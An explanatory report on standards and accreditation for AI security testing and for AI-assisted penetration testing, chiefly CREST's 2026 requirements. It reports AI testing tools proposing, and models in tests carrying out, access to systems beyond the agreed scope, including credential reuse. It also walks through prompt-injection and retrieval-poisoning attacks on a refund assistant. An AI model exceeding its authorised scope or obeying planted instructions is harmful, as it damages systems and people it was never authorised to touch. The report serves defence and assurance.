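# Standards for AI security and for the use of AI in cybersecurity services

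## How standards, certification and accreditation work in cybersecurity

Standards for AI in cybersecurity cover how an organisation should protect an AI system from attack and how a firm that sells security services should use AI in its own work. A standard here is a published document of requirements or guidance, voluntary unless a law, a contract or an approval scheme makes it binding. The organisations writing these standards include CREST, a membership body for security firms; ETSI, a European standards organisation; the European Union; and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All of them are building on or around a system of tests, certificates and approvals that existed before they took an interest in AI.

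### Three questions about one penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. Testers use the tools and techniques an adversary might use, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *CHECK penetration testing*. Suppose a bank has put a chatbot on its website, connected it to customer accounts, and hired a security firm to attack it. The firm's testers run their own AI agent, which probes the site and drafts the findings.

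AI security covers the protection of an AI system, its data, its model and the tools connected to it. For example, a bank's chatbot is not adequately protected if a tester could type a message that makes it reveal another customer's balance.

Whether the firm uses AI properly depends on how it uses the testers' agent, not on the chatbot. The bank would want to know whether the agent kept to the systems the two sides had agreed on, where the bank's data went when the agent passed it to a model, and whether a person checked the findings before they reached the report. A service in which the provider uses AI to do part of the work is an AI-enabled security service.

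Testing the security of AI systems is a distinct skill. A team with long experience of web applications could supervise its AI agent perfectly and still never think of the message that makes the chatbot give access to the accounts. A firm that uses no AI tools may be very good at testing AI systems. If the firm lacks this skill, a clean report gives the bank very little evidence that the chatbot is safe.

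### The formal chain

Conformity assessment is the general term for checking anything against stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, classifies these checks by who performs them. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.) A security firm makes a declaration when it checks itself and issues a statement. A client makes a second-party check when it audits the firm before signing a contract. Certification is a statement from a third party that is independent of the firm and has no interest as a user. Accreditation is also a third-party statement, but it applies only to bodies that assess others, and it confirms that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent, impartial and consistent.

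Say the bank wants proof that the security firm looks after client data. The chain then runs as follows.

1. ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 27001, a management system standard, meaning one for how an organisation governs an activity rather than for the security of a particular product. ISO goes no further than that and issues no certificates.
2. A certification body audits the security firm against ISO/IEC 27001 and issues the certificate. The certifier has requirements of its own to meet: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management system audits in general, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 for information security in particular.
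3. A national accreditation body assesses the certifier against those requirements. In the UK this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* guidance has a phrase for the job, "checking the checkers".
4. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, and UK law obliges UKAS to undergo regular peer evaluation.

Accreditation bodies cooperate internationally through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. This organisation took over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

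The standard an assessor must meet depends on what the assessor does. UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 17065 for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17024 for bodies that certify individuals. The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What that body does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | National accreditation bodies | Assess certifiers, laboratories and inspectors |
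| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit how an organisation governs an activity |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify that a particular product or service meets requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measure or test something by a set procedure and report the result |

The difference between the second and third rows matters for AI. A certificate for a management system is evidence about a company's practices, but the company may still ship an insecure chatbot. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, names ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard when third parties assess high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The report also gives a reason to look at practices. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so assessors of medical devices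 used to insist on auditing a software maker's whole quality system.

A statement of conformity does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Certifiers do not generally have to be accredited, and ISO warns buyers not to assume that an unaccredited certifier is a bad one. The UK government, however, recognises only UKAS accreditation for organisations operating in the UK, with limited exceptions. The Department for Business and Trade warns that a body may be committing an offence if it falsely suggests it holds accreditation in the statutory sense.

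### What CREST means by "accreditation"

CREST, in *About Membership*, calls itself "the leading accreditation body for cyber security service providers". It writes a standard for a type of provider, such as penetration testing firms, assesses a firm against it and awards the firm a status. In the formal vocabulary, this looks like certification of a service rather than accreditation. One organisation can both own a certification scheme and assess firms under it, but CREST's procedure lacks the third step of the chain, in which a national accreditation body assesses the certifier.

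"CREST accreditation" is best read as a proper name for CREST's own approval, because accreditation in the ISO/IEC 17000 sense covers at most part of what CREST does. The standard defines an accreditation body only as an authoritative body that performs accreditation, and under a note to that definition the authority can come from contracts or market acceptance as well as from government, so CREST could arguably qualify. A penetration testing firm might also be a conformity assessment body, and so a proper object of accreditation, because it tests things. But CREST also accredits firms for incident response and for running security operations centres, and a firm that is removing an intruder from a network is not assessing conformity.

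NCC Group, a security firm based in Manchester, illustrates the difference between the two meanings. It offers a CREST-certified security operations centre and has also held UKAS accreditation as a testing laboratory since 2013, according to UKAS's *Case study*. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the firm lists security evaluations under several named NCSC schemes and tests of 5G network equipment, but not ordinary penetration tests for commercial clients. A buyer who hears that NCC Group is "accredited" would therefore have to ask which body accredited it and for which services.

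### The schemes for security firms before AI

According to *Our Vision*, CREST has been working since 2006 and has more than 500 accredited member companies. Joining is voluntary, and a firm applies separately for each kind of service. Under the procedure in CREST's *Accreditation overview*, the firm submits proof of professional indemnity insurance, sample contracts, its processes for quality, information security and complaints, and its method for delivering the service. CREST replies within six weeks. It may also audit the firm on site, but does not promise to. An applicant that falls short has 90 days to resubmit without paying again. Membership lasts a year, and CREST's *Our Mission* describes the renewal as "lighter touch". Most of the evidence is therefore documents, which show more about how a firm has arranged to work than about how a given test went.

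CREST also runs examinations for individuals, but a firm can win accreditation without employing anyone who has passed one. Under CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, assessors consider the team's skills, experience and any qualifications its members hold. After accreditation, CREST relies on codes of conduct and a complaints process for discipline. Its *Code of Conduct* (2024) makes consultants accountable for following the policies of the member company they work for. In an older notice, *What's changing?*, CREST admitted that it had "little ability to enforce any sanction or remediation activity" when individuals misbehaved, and gave that as a reason for asking them to sign a code themselves.

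CHECK is the government's scheme, run by the NCSC, which approves companies to test the systems of central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets stricter requirements for testers than CREST does. Every member of a test team must be registered, have security clearance and hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, which must be at least "Practitioner" for a team member and "Principal" for a team leader. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* lists CREST examinations among the technical certificates that testers need to keep those titles valid.

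The NCSC also checks the work itself. According to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), CHECK companies must send it their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and it samples them at random through the year. This gives it stronger evidence than written procedures would. However, the guide also states that the NCSC has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems, and it tells buyers to verify suppliers' claims themselves. A buyer who needs an AI system tested would similarly have to verify the supplier's claims if its approval covers only networks and web applications.

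Only some customers have to use a CHECK company. *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, UK government guidance last updated in February 2022, covers the tests expected of organisations that connect to the government's shared public-sector network. It directs central government bodies to CHECK members. Other organisations may turn to CREST-approved services or to two smaller schemes, Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme.

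The Bank of England and the financial regulators have used CBEST since 2014 to test how well important banks and market infrastructures withstand a realistic attack. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank's 2024 guide for participants, says that a regulator normally requests the assessment, though a firm may propose one itself and an incident can prompt one. The firm hires one company to work out who would plausibly attack it and how, and then a penetration testing provider to act out those scenarios. Only a small control group inside the firm knows the exercise is under way. Both providers must hold CBEST accreditation from CREST, so a firm whose regulator requests an assessment will rely on CREST even if it has never chosen to.

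Formal standards played little part in penetration testing. For *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people from testing firms, their clients and industry bodies, when the NCSC's predecessor, CESG, still ran CHECK. Testing firms had adopted ISO/IEC 27001 to show that they protected client data. They made little use of technical standards such as the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products, because it requires a lot of information about the system and is poorly suited to testing live networks for clients who want results quickly. The interviewees strongly opposed any new standard for individual testers because, they said, techniques changed too fast for a standards document to keep up. They generally thought well of CREST and CHECK, although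 a few complained that such schemes were not independent enough of the industry they governed.

### Why AI needs added rules

The objection about speed applies more strongly to AI, where some attacks have no close counterpart in older software. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. Scanning the server that runs the model will not find this, because the fault lies in what the model has learned. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a message typed into a chatbot or a line hidden in a web page or email that the chatbot later opens. A language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's words as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. There is no simple patch, so a defender also has to limit what the model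 can access and do.

Variable output makes both harder to test for. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal one time and a customer's balance the next. Suppose an injected message works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so a tester who tried only 20 times would probably report the chatbot as safe. It takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. A test procedure for AI therefore has to specify how many attempts to make and what failure rate counts as a finding. The supplier may also replace the model a month later, and the test result would then no longer describe the system in use.

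The existing rules give more help on testers' own use of AI. CHECK companies must describe their tools to the customer beforehand, so that the customer understands the tools are safe and come from trusted sources. Apart from what goes into the report, they may not take sensitive client data off the customer's network, which on a plain reading rules out sending it to a model hosted elsewhere. Automated scanners are allowed, but a company that relies heavily on them without interpreting the results falls below the standard. However, the NCSC wrote these rules for ordinary software, and the November 2024 version doesn't cover how far an AI agent may act unsupervised or who is responsible for its mistakes. CREST has since gone further, and its published list of standards now includes responsible AI use among the general requirements for every accredited company, along with an annex on AI-enabled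 penetration testing.

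## CREST's requirements for security firms that use AI

CREST wrote its AI rules quickly. Some members were discussing possible principles in February 2026, and CREST began taking applications for assessment from firms on 28 July. The rules cover a security firm's own use of AI, such as the agent that probes the bank's website in the earlier example. A separate standard, launched in August, covers tests of a client's AI system (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

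### From a survey to a standard

CREST started by surveying its market and published the results in March. Jones (2026) reports in *CREST Research* that the survey covered 62 cybersecurity providers in 19 countries. Of these, 69% used AI in penetration testing, 76% had increased their use over the past year, and 85% expected clients to ask about it. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network), but only 9% for autonomous testing by AI agents. Most firms relied on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

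Even if CREST had drawn the 62 firms at random, the 69% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 11.5 percentage points, giving a range of about 57% to 81%. The sample probably wasn't random. CREST's press release (Simpson, 2026) describes the respondents as CREST-accredited organisations, and firms that care about AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

The 76% is also hard to interpret, because if only 69% of firms use AI in penetration testing, 76% of all firms cannot have increased that use. The figure may be a share of the users, which would make it about 52% of the whole sample, or it may include AI use elsewhere in the business. The 85% is sellers' forecast of what buyers will ask, so it is weak evidence of what buyers want. Still, CREST needed the survey mainly to show that AI use was common enough to need rules, and 57% would be enough for that.

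The principles came out of a roundtable in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, where CREST staff met senior people from member companies. Some companies had used AI to cut the preparation and reporting phases of a test from weeks to days. They were warier of using it for the core of a test or on live systems, and one participant said, "The AI guard rail is me." They also worried about tools that were little more than a wrapper around another company's model, weak audit trails and unclear liability. According to Jones, labour savings don't directly make tests cheaper, partly because firms have to pay for the systems and people that check the AI's work.

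The roundtable proposed nine principles. CREST then compared them with existing frameworks, collected comments from members and industry leaders, and had its technical committee validate them (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). The version that CREST last updated on 22 May reads roughly as follows.

| Principle | What a firm that follows it does |
|---|---|
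| 1. Accountability and governance | Defines what it uses AI for, assesses the effect on clients and applies controls in proportion to the risk |
| 2. Transparency of use | Tells clients about AI use that may affect the service, their data or their risk |
| 3. Documentation and auditability | Keeps records that let someone trace how it used AI and how it reached its conclusions |
| 4. Boundaries and control | Has competent people oversee AI, including autonomous AI, and uses technical and procedural controls to keep it to its authorised purpose |
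| 5. Data handling, sovereignty and client control | Tells clients whether their data may train a model or leave an agreed jurisdiction |
| 6. Security and confidentiality | Protects prompts and AI outputs as well as client data |
| 7. Secure development of AI tooling | Builds, integrates and maintains its AI tools securely |
| 8. Supply chain assurance | Identifies the outside AI suppliers it depends on and assesses their risks |
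| 9. Resilience and business continuity | Plans for an AI service failing and keeps a fallback where practical |

Much of this would apply to any cloud software that handles confidential data. The fourth principle is the most specific to AI, because ordinary software doesn't usually choose its own targets. The text also has many qualifiers, such as "proportionate", "where relevant" and "where practical". These make sense for a membership that ranges from small consultancies to IBM, but without an agreed meaning of "proportionate", an assessor would struggle to fail a firm whose controls fall short of it.

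CREST launched its AI Charter on 12 June. Simpson (2026), in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*, counted about 60 signatories in 15 countries, more than a tenth of CREST's membership. Poireault, who dates the launch to 9 July, counted 73, and by the end of July there were over 100. Under the text CREST published, signatories agree only to support the principles publicly, by recognising them as a practical foundation and by "helping shape trusted AI-enabled cybersecurity services". Poireault's article treats the nine principles as requirements, which goes further than the charter's wording. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, told Poireault it was "absolutely critical" to move quickly to standards that can be independently assessed.

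CREST published those requirements on 28 July. By then, more than 50 members had started the process, according to the launch announcement (Simpson, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reported that the first ten firms had the accreditation by early September: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They are in seven countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. Ten firms are less than 2% of CREST's membership, so a buyer who insisted on the accreditation that autumn would have had few suppliers to choose from.

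### Which requirements are optional

Published accounts seem to differ on whether CREST's July requirements are optional. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* described them as an optional module that would not affect standard memberships. In *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, Denis Kucinic describes part of them as a baseline for accredited firms. Kucinic is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, a Canadian testing firm in the first cohort.

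The disagreement arises because CREST changed two documents at once. It added a section on responsible AI use, Domain 7, to its Company General Requirements, which apply to every accredited firm. It also added Annex B, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, to its standard for penetration testing firms. Simpson's announcement places Domain 7 among "the requirements that CREST sets for all service providers", while CREST lists the annex under "supplementary annexes". Domain 7 is therefore compulsory and Annex B is optional, as Kucinic says. Sims, in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards*, also calls only the penetration testing requirements "optional".

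It is less clear when Domain 7 starts to apply to firms that already hold CREST accreditation. In the announcement, Simpson invites firms to apply for assessment against both additions together but sets no deadline for those that don't. The yearly renewal would be the natural time to check, but CREST calls it "lighter touch".

Domain 7 applies wherever AI could materially affect client confidentiality, the service, professional judgement, legal obligations or what the client receives. According to Kucinic, CREST defines "material" broadly to cover any AI that processes, generates or summarises client information, including logs, screenshots and source code, so a tester who asks a chatbot to summarise a single log file has made material use of AI. The firm must have a policy on AI use, restrict tools it has not approved, oversee how AI is used, and make sure its staff understand AI's limitations.

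Packetlabs is one example of how a firm can comply. It processes client data only in the client's agreed region, and if no suitable AI service is available there, its testers work without one. It bans personal AI accounts. A client can ask for a test with no AI at all, though Packetlabs will rescope the job and quote a new price. Kucinic writes that the new rules changed how Packetlabs documents its practices, not how it performs tests. Its practices may already have been good, but the firm is advertising its accreditation, and the remark suggests that a firm can pass the assessment mainly by writing down what it already does.

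### An attack just outside the agreed scope

CREST says the annex provides assurance that a firm uses AI "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". Kucinic lists the annex's six parts, numbered PT-AI.1 to PT-AI.6, and an example shows how they would work together.

Suppose the bank has agreed to a test of its website, its chatbot and the two servers behind them. The security firm's AI tool finds a password on one server, detects another machine on the same network, and suggests trying the password there. That machine runs an outside supplier's payroll and isn't part of the agreed test. Logging in to it without permission could be a crime, even if it is easy and does no damage.

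Similar incidents have occurred in practice. In the summer of 2026, while four companies' models (OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's) were undergoing security tests, they reached real systems, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they used basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

Domain 7 applies before the test begins. An assessor would check that the firm had approved the tool and that the tester had been taught its limits. The table then covers the six parts of the annex. Its last column is inferred from the requirements and is not CREST's wording.

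| Part of Annex B | What the firm should do | Record an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI.1: AI in the testing methodology | Decide beforehand whether the tool may only propose attacks or may also carry them out, and make a qualified tester responsible for the outcome | The written method and the responsible tester's name in the project file |
| PT-AI.2: scope, authorisation and rules of engagement | Leave the payroll machine alone unless the bank and the supplier approve a wider scope | The signed list of systems, the tool's log of its proposal, and either the tester's refusal or an approval dated before any attempt |
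| PT-AI.3: protection of test data | Control where the password and the details of the machine go | Settings and contracts that show which AI service received them, in which country, and how long it keeps them |
| PT-AI.4: control of AI-generated offensive content | Keep any attack code the tool has written away from live systems until a tester has reviewed it | A review entry for the code and a log that shows whether it ran |
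| PT-AI.5: validation of AI-assisted findings | Treat the tool's claim that the password works on the payroll machine as unproven, and have a tester decide what the evidence supports | The tester's notes, with the name of the person who set the severity rating |
| PT-AI.6: AI-assisted reporting and remediation | Have an expert correct the draft report, which should state that nobody tested the payroll machine | The AI's draft, the reviewer's changes and the sign-off |

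Refusing the proposal makes the test less realistic, because a real intruder would try the password. A good tester would tell the bank about the shared network straight away and ask whether the bank and the supplier want to extend the test. If they don't, the report can still warn that the password might work elsewhere.

The log for PT-AI.2 is probably the most useful record in the table, because the tool produces it during the job. A firm can write its methodology, data policy and review procedure without running a test. An assessor can learn from those documents that the firm forbids attacks outside the scope, but needs the log of a real test to check whether the tool stayed inside it. CREST mostly assesses documents, so a buyer who wants more evidence could ask the firm for a redacted log from a recent job.

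How the firm stopped the attack also matters. If the tool could reach the payroll machine and only the tester's refusal prevented the attack, one careless click would have let it through. A network rule that blocks every address outside the agreed list doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Under its fourth principle, CREST asks for both technical and procedural controls. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026), a summary of newer CREST research, lists network restrictions, access permissions, monitoring and stop conditions as ways to contain an AI tool that behaves unexpectedly.

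### Who wrote the rules

CREST developed the requirements with its volunteer AI Working Group. Members typically contribute through occasional workshops, consultations and document reviews alongside their day jobs, according to CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity*. The page credits people from 48 companies, ranging from large firms such as IBM, EY and Capgemini to small testing specialists. Many of these companies sell the services that CREST accredits.

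The obvious objection is that security firms are writing the rules for their own assessment. William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, is on the working group's list, and his firm was in the first cohort. Simpson's launch announcement quotes three outside executives praising the new standards: Wright, Chris Oakley of LRQA and Sanjay Verma of CyberZone Global. All three are on the list. None of this is improper, but a reader of the announcement might have mistaken them for independent customers, when they had helped produce the standards.

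CREST says that anyone with relevant expertise can join the group, whether or not they belong to CREST, and that the group includes regulators and academics. It describes the work as non-commercial. However, the list of contributors names no regulator, government department or university, though it gives no employer for a few volunteers. Regulators may have contributed without wanting to be credited. In any case, letting anyone with expertise join doesn't guarantee a balanced group, because a bank that buys two tests a year has much less reason to send someone to the workshops than a firm that sells two hundred.

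The first cohort gives the objection only limited support. Of its ten firms, only Closed Door Security appears on the working group's list, so the other nine passed without a named person in the group. Industry experts write most technical standards, because few other people know enough about the work. But CREST both writes the standard and assesses the firms, and no national accreditation body checks it, so the working group's membership matters more here.

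CREST openly told Poireault that its model was "one of self-regulation" and that it hoped the charter would make regulation "less necessary". The firms assessed under the rules may also become more involved in writing them, since Simpson announced that firms in the founding cohort would have "the opportunity to help shape the future evolution of AI assurance". CREST could answer much of the criticism by publishing the comments it receives on each draft and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

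The group's commercial interests matter most on the question of how much an AI tool may do alone. Firms that sell the time of skilled testers have a reason to favour a rule that keeps those testers in charge. *Human-led, AI-assisted testing* (Peapell, 2026) argues that AI will not replace penetration testers yet, and the working group's list includes Shaun Peapell of the security firm Rootshell. Aikido, which has its own commercial interest because it sells autonomous testing, has published minimum safety requirements for AI testing tools. It concedes that autonomous systems will miss some issues, as humans do, but argues that they can find exploitable weaknesses faster and on a larger scale than occasional tests by people.

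### Human supervision and autonomous testing

Kucinic reports that Annex B explicitly excludes fully autonomous offensive AI, meaning AI that carries out attacks without human supervision. This affects few firms so far, as only 9% of firms in the March survey reported autonomous testing by agents. Pogorelec describes a later CREST study of 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, which imitates a particular attacker. The study found that 81% of them used AI beyond experiments. One commercial provider let AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question did.

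On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that bears on this rule. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's builders had modelled the likely threats, put the design through a security review and planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus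 for all organisations".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, so the public version might not match its results. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In a comparison of openly downloadable models with the leading ones, AISI also noted that its simulated networks lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. A testing firm with an ordinary subscription would probably get worse results against a bank with a competent security team.

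Even so, after this result CREST cannot justify the exclusion by arguing that AI lacks the skill to break into a well-designed network alone. Kucinic's view that AI "can't replace professional judgement" must therefore refer to other parts of the job, such as deciding what the client has authorised, avoiding damage, and working out which weaknesses matter to the business.

AISI's Zero Energy simulation tests whether a model can find and use a route through a network. A penetration tester must also leave off-limits systems such as the payroll machine alone, keep live services running and give the client findings that another person can reproduce. A buyer can learn little about these from the simulation, and a model could score 12 out of 12 on it and still be unsafe to use in a bank. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that AISI also tested, stays within its authorised scope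 better than its predecessor did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a bank a failure rate to put in a contract.

Close supervision can also make a test less realistic. Suppose an AI tool proposes 200 steps and a tester takes five minutes to approve each one. The approvals alone would take almost 17 hours, about three times as long as the quickest complete run in AISI's test. The test would then be too slow to show a bank whether its security team can catch a fast automated attack. CREST's November study acknowledges this problem, according to Pogorelec. It recommends that firms record how approvals changed the test conditions and consider how that affects the conclusions.

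Much therefore depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A strict reading would require a person to approve every attack. A looser reading would let an agent choose and carry out attacks within technical limits, as long as a qualified tester watched it, could stop it at any moment, and checked each finding afterwards. CREST's fourth principle seems to allow the looser arrangement, because it requires competent people to oversee "autonomous or semi-autonomous activities", which implies that such activities will take place. Kucinic says that Packetlabs uses AI only under testers' direct supervision, but other accredited firms may set different limits.

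The effect of the exclusion is also open to interpretation. It might forbid an accredited firm from running fully autonomous attacks, or it might only mean that the accreditation gives no assurance about them. In the second case, a firm could sell an unsupervised test alongside its accredited service, and a client who saw the CREST badge might assume that it covered both. Clients should ask which activities their supplier's accreditation includes. They might also want autonomous testing to require their explicit approval, as 62% of respondents in the November study thought it should. In the same study, 92% thought that sending client information to an external AI service should require the client's explicit approval.

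The looser reading, which does not require a person to approve each step, is better. It keeps a responsible person in charge and protects systems outside the scope, while still letting a client find out how its defences cope with an attack at machine speed. But it relies much more on the limits that keep the AI within scope, the means of stopping it and the log of its actions, so CREST would have to test these directly rather than accept a description of them. Requiring approval for each step would be simpler to assess, but it would become harder to justify as more attackers use AI that acts without human approval.

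### Planned extensions to other services

Annex B covers only penetration testing. CREST plans similar rules for firms that use AI in threat-led penetration testing, threat intelligence, incident response and security operations. Its working group's roadmap lists all four as "coming soon", without dates. The roadmap may be out of date, since it also lists the standard for testing AI systems as "coming soon", though that standard opened in August.

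CREST will not be able to use the annex unchanged for security operations centres, where analysts watch a client's network for signs of attack. The roundtable's participants were already using AI in these centres to suppress duplicate alerts, reduce false alarms and pass cases to senior staff. The main danger there is that AI discards an alert about a real attack. The rule about staying within scope would not catch that mistake. An assessor would want to know how often someone checks a sample of the discarded alerts, and how many real attacks those checks have found.

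The extension to threat-led testing could have the widest effect, because the Bank of England's CBEST scheme already requires testing providers to hold a CREST accreditation. If CREST made its AI rules part of that accreditation, banks and their suppliers would have to follow them whenever a regulator asked for a test. Until the extensions appear, only one of the two July additions, Domain 7, applies to these services. It requires a firm to govern its use of AI but doesn't describe good AI-assisted monitoring or incident response.

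## CREST's requirements for firms that test AI systems

On 25 August 2026 CREST opened a separate accreditation, Security Testing of AI, for tests of clients' AI systems, which Annex B doesn't cover. Nick Benson said members had asked for it because clients wanted to know more about members' credentials. He said offering such tests was different from showing the ability to do them well.

### What CREST assesses

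Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* lists six areas in which firms are assessed: technical expertise, testing methods, governance and quality controls, tools, the process for evaluating AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind their conclusions. IoT Insider adds the competence of individual practitioners.

As with Annex B, a firm can show most of this on paper, but an assessor needs records of tests to judge the evidence. Tarre writes that under the scheme, a firm's methods get as much scrutiny as its findings. However, none of the launch reports mentions a practical exercise in which the applicant attacks a deliberately flawed chatbot. Without one, CREST may struggle to distinguish a firm that can carry out a prompt injection from one that can only describe it.

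Applicants must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms outside CREST may apply for both. Tarre describes the older accreditation as an established baseline. Such a baseline is useful because an AI assistant is usually part of an ordinary website with a login page and a database, and a tester who can manipulate the assistant but can't check the login page may miss the easier way in. The rule burdens specialist AI testing firms, which must build a conventional testing practice or stay out of the scheme.

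In July Simpson promised "technology-agnostic" requirements, which probably means that they don't depend on a particular model or supplier. The launch reports describe a scheme for generative AI and systems that use language models, so a bank that wants a test of its fraud detector, which sorts payments into suspicious and normal, shouldn't assume that the accreditation covers it. Attacks on such a detector also differ from attacks on generative AI. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists evasion as a main threat to models of this kind. An attacker might adjust a fraudulent payment until the model classes it as normal.

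### Ten places to attack

CREST treats the model as one part of a larger target, and Tarre lists the other parts that a test may have to cover. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions and pays refunds. Before the model answers, the system searches the shop's documents and adds relevant passages to the text the model reads, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The examples below do not come from CREST.

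| Part | In the shop's assistant | What a tester could try |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The website, login and chat window | Open another customer's chat by changing a number in the web address |
| Prompts and system instructions | Hidden text that tells the model to refund at most £50 without a photo of the damage | Persuade the model to reveal or ignore the limit |
| Retrieval | The search that picks the passages | Ask questions that bring up documents meant for staff |
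| Data sources | Help articles and old support tickets | Write a ticket with instructions for the model in it |
| Memory | Notes about a customer that carry over between chats | Get the assistant to save a false note, then come back a week later |
| Tools | The refund function | Obtain a refund on someone else's order |
| Plugins | A courier's parcel-tracking add-on | Hide instructions in a tracking update |
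| Interfaces (APIs) | The payment system's connection for other software | Send it a refund request without going through the model |
| Orchestration | The code that passes messages between the model, the search and the tools | Cause an error halfway through and see whether the refund goes out twice |
| Downstream systems | Emails to staff and the shop's accounts | Get a malicious link into an email that the assistant drafts |

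Buyers can use the list when they agree the scope of a test, because a supplier that quotes for "a chatbot test" may plan to cover only the second row.

### What a web test would miss

Suppose the shop has already paid for a conventional web test and passed. Customers could not open each other's orders, the forms rejected malicious code, and the payment system rejected unauthorized requests.

A fraudster then opens a support ticket written to look like a memo to staff. According to the fake memo, customers who report damaged headphones no longer need to send a photo and should be refunded at once. Overnight, the shop's software adds the ticket to the documents the assistant can search. The next day, the fraudster logs in from another account and asks about a pair of damaged headphones. The search returns the ticket, the model treats it as shop policy, and the refund tool pays out £400.

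A web scanner would detect nothing wrong at any step. The ticket is plain English with no code in it, and the payment system receives a well-formed request from an assistant that has permission to make it. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues more generally that test suites designed for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, fail on AI.

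A careful web tester might notice that the payment system never checks whether a photo exists, but would have less reason to suspect that an outsider could exploit this by writing a ticket. CyberCX, an Australian security firm owned by Accenture, found a similar fault in real AI applications that relied on the model's own text to record whom it was acting for and what that person was allowed to see. According to the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), whose lead author is Dimitri Vedeneev, the right prompt could overwrite that record.

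The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the links in such an attack separately. For the shop, that would mean four checks.

1. Submit a ticket with a harmless test instruction through the normal form, wait for the shop's software to process it, and see whether the search returns it for a realistic question.
2. See whether the model acts on the instruction. The payment records are better evidence than the chat, because the assistant may announce a refund that it never made.
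3. Send an oversized refund request straight to the payment system. If the £50 limit exists only in the model's hidden instructions, the request will go through.
4. Search the documents with different customers' credentials. If one customer's search returns another's private ticket, the system has failed, even if the model would have declined to repeat the contents.

The third check suggests that the best repair is to have the payment system itself check the order's owner, the amount and the photo. A planted ticket may still fool the model, but it can't trigger a £400 payout. Rewriting the hidden instructions would be cheaper, but it would leave the decision with the model, which the fraudster has already fooled.

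The guide also tells testers to try long conversations, because a model that refuses at first may comply by the tenth message. When staff must approve an action, testers should check whether false urgency or a flood of requests leads them to approve it wrongly.

### When the same attack sometimes fails

Suppose the tester repeats the headphones attack 60 times and gets three refunds. This is clearly a finding for the shop, since each refund costs it £400, though a similar result in ordinary software might pass for a glitch. At a 5% success rate, the fraudster makes an average of £20 per attempt, and attempts cost almost nothing.

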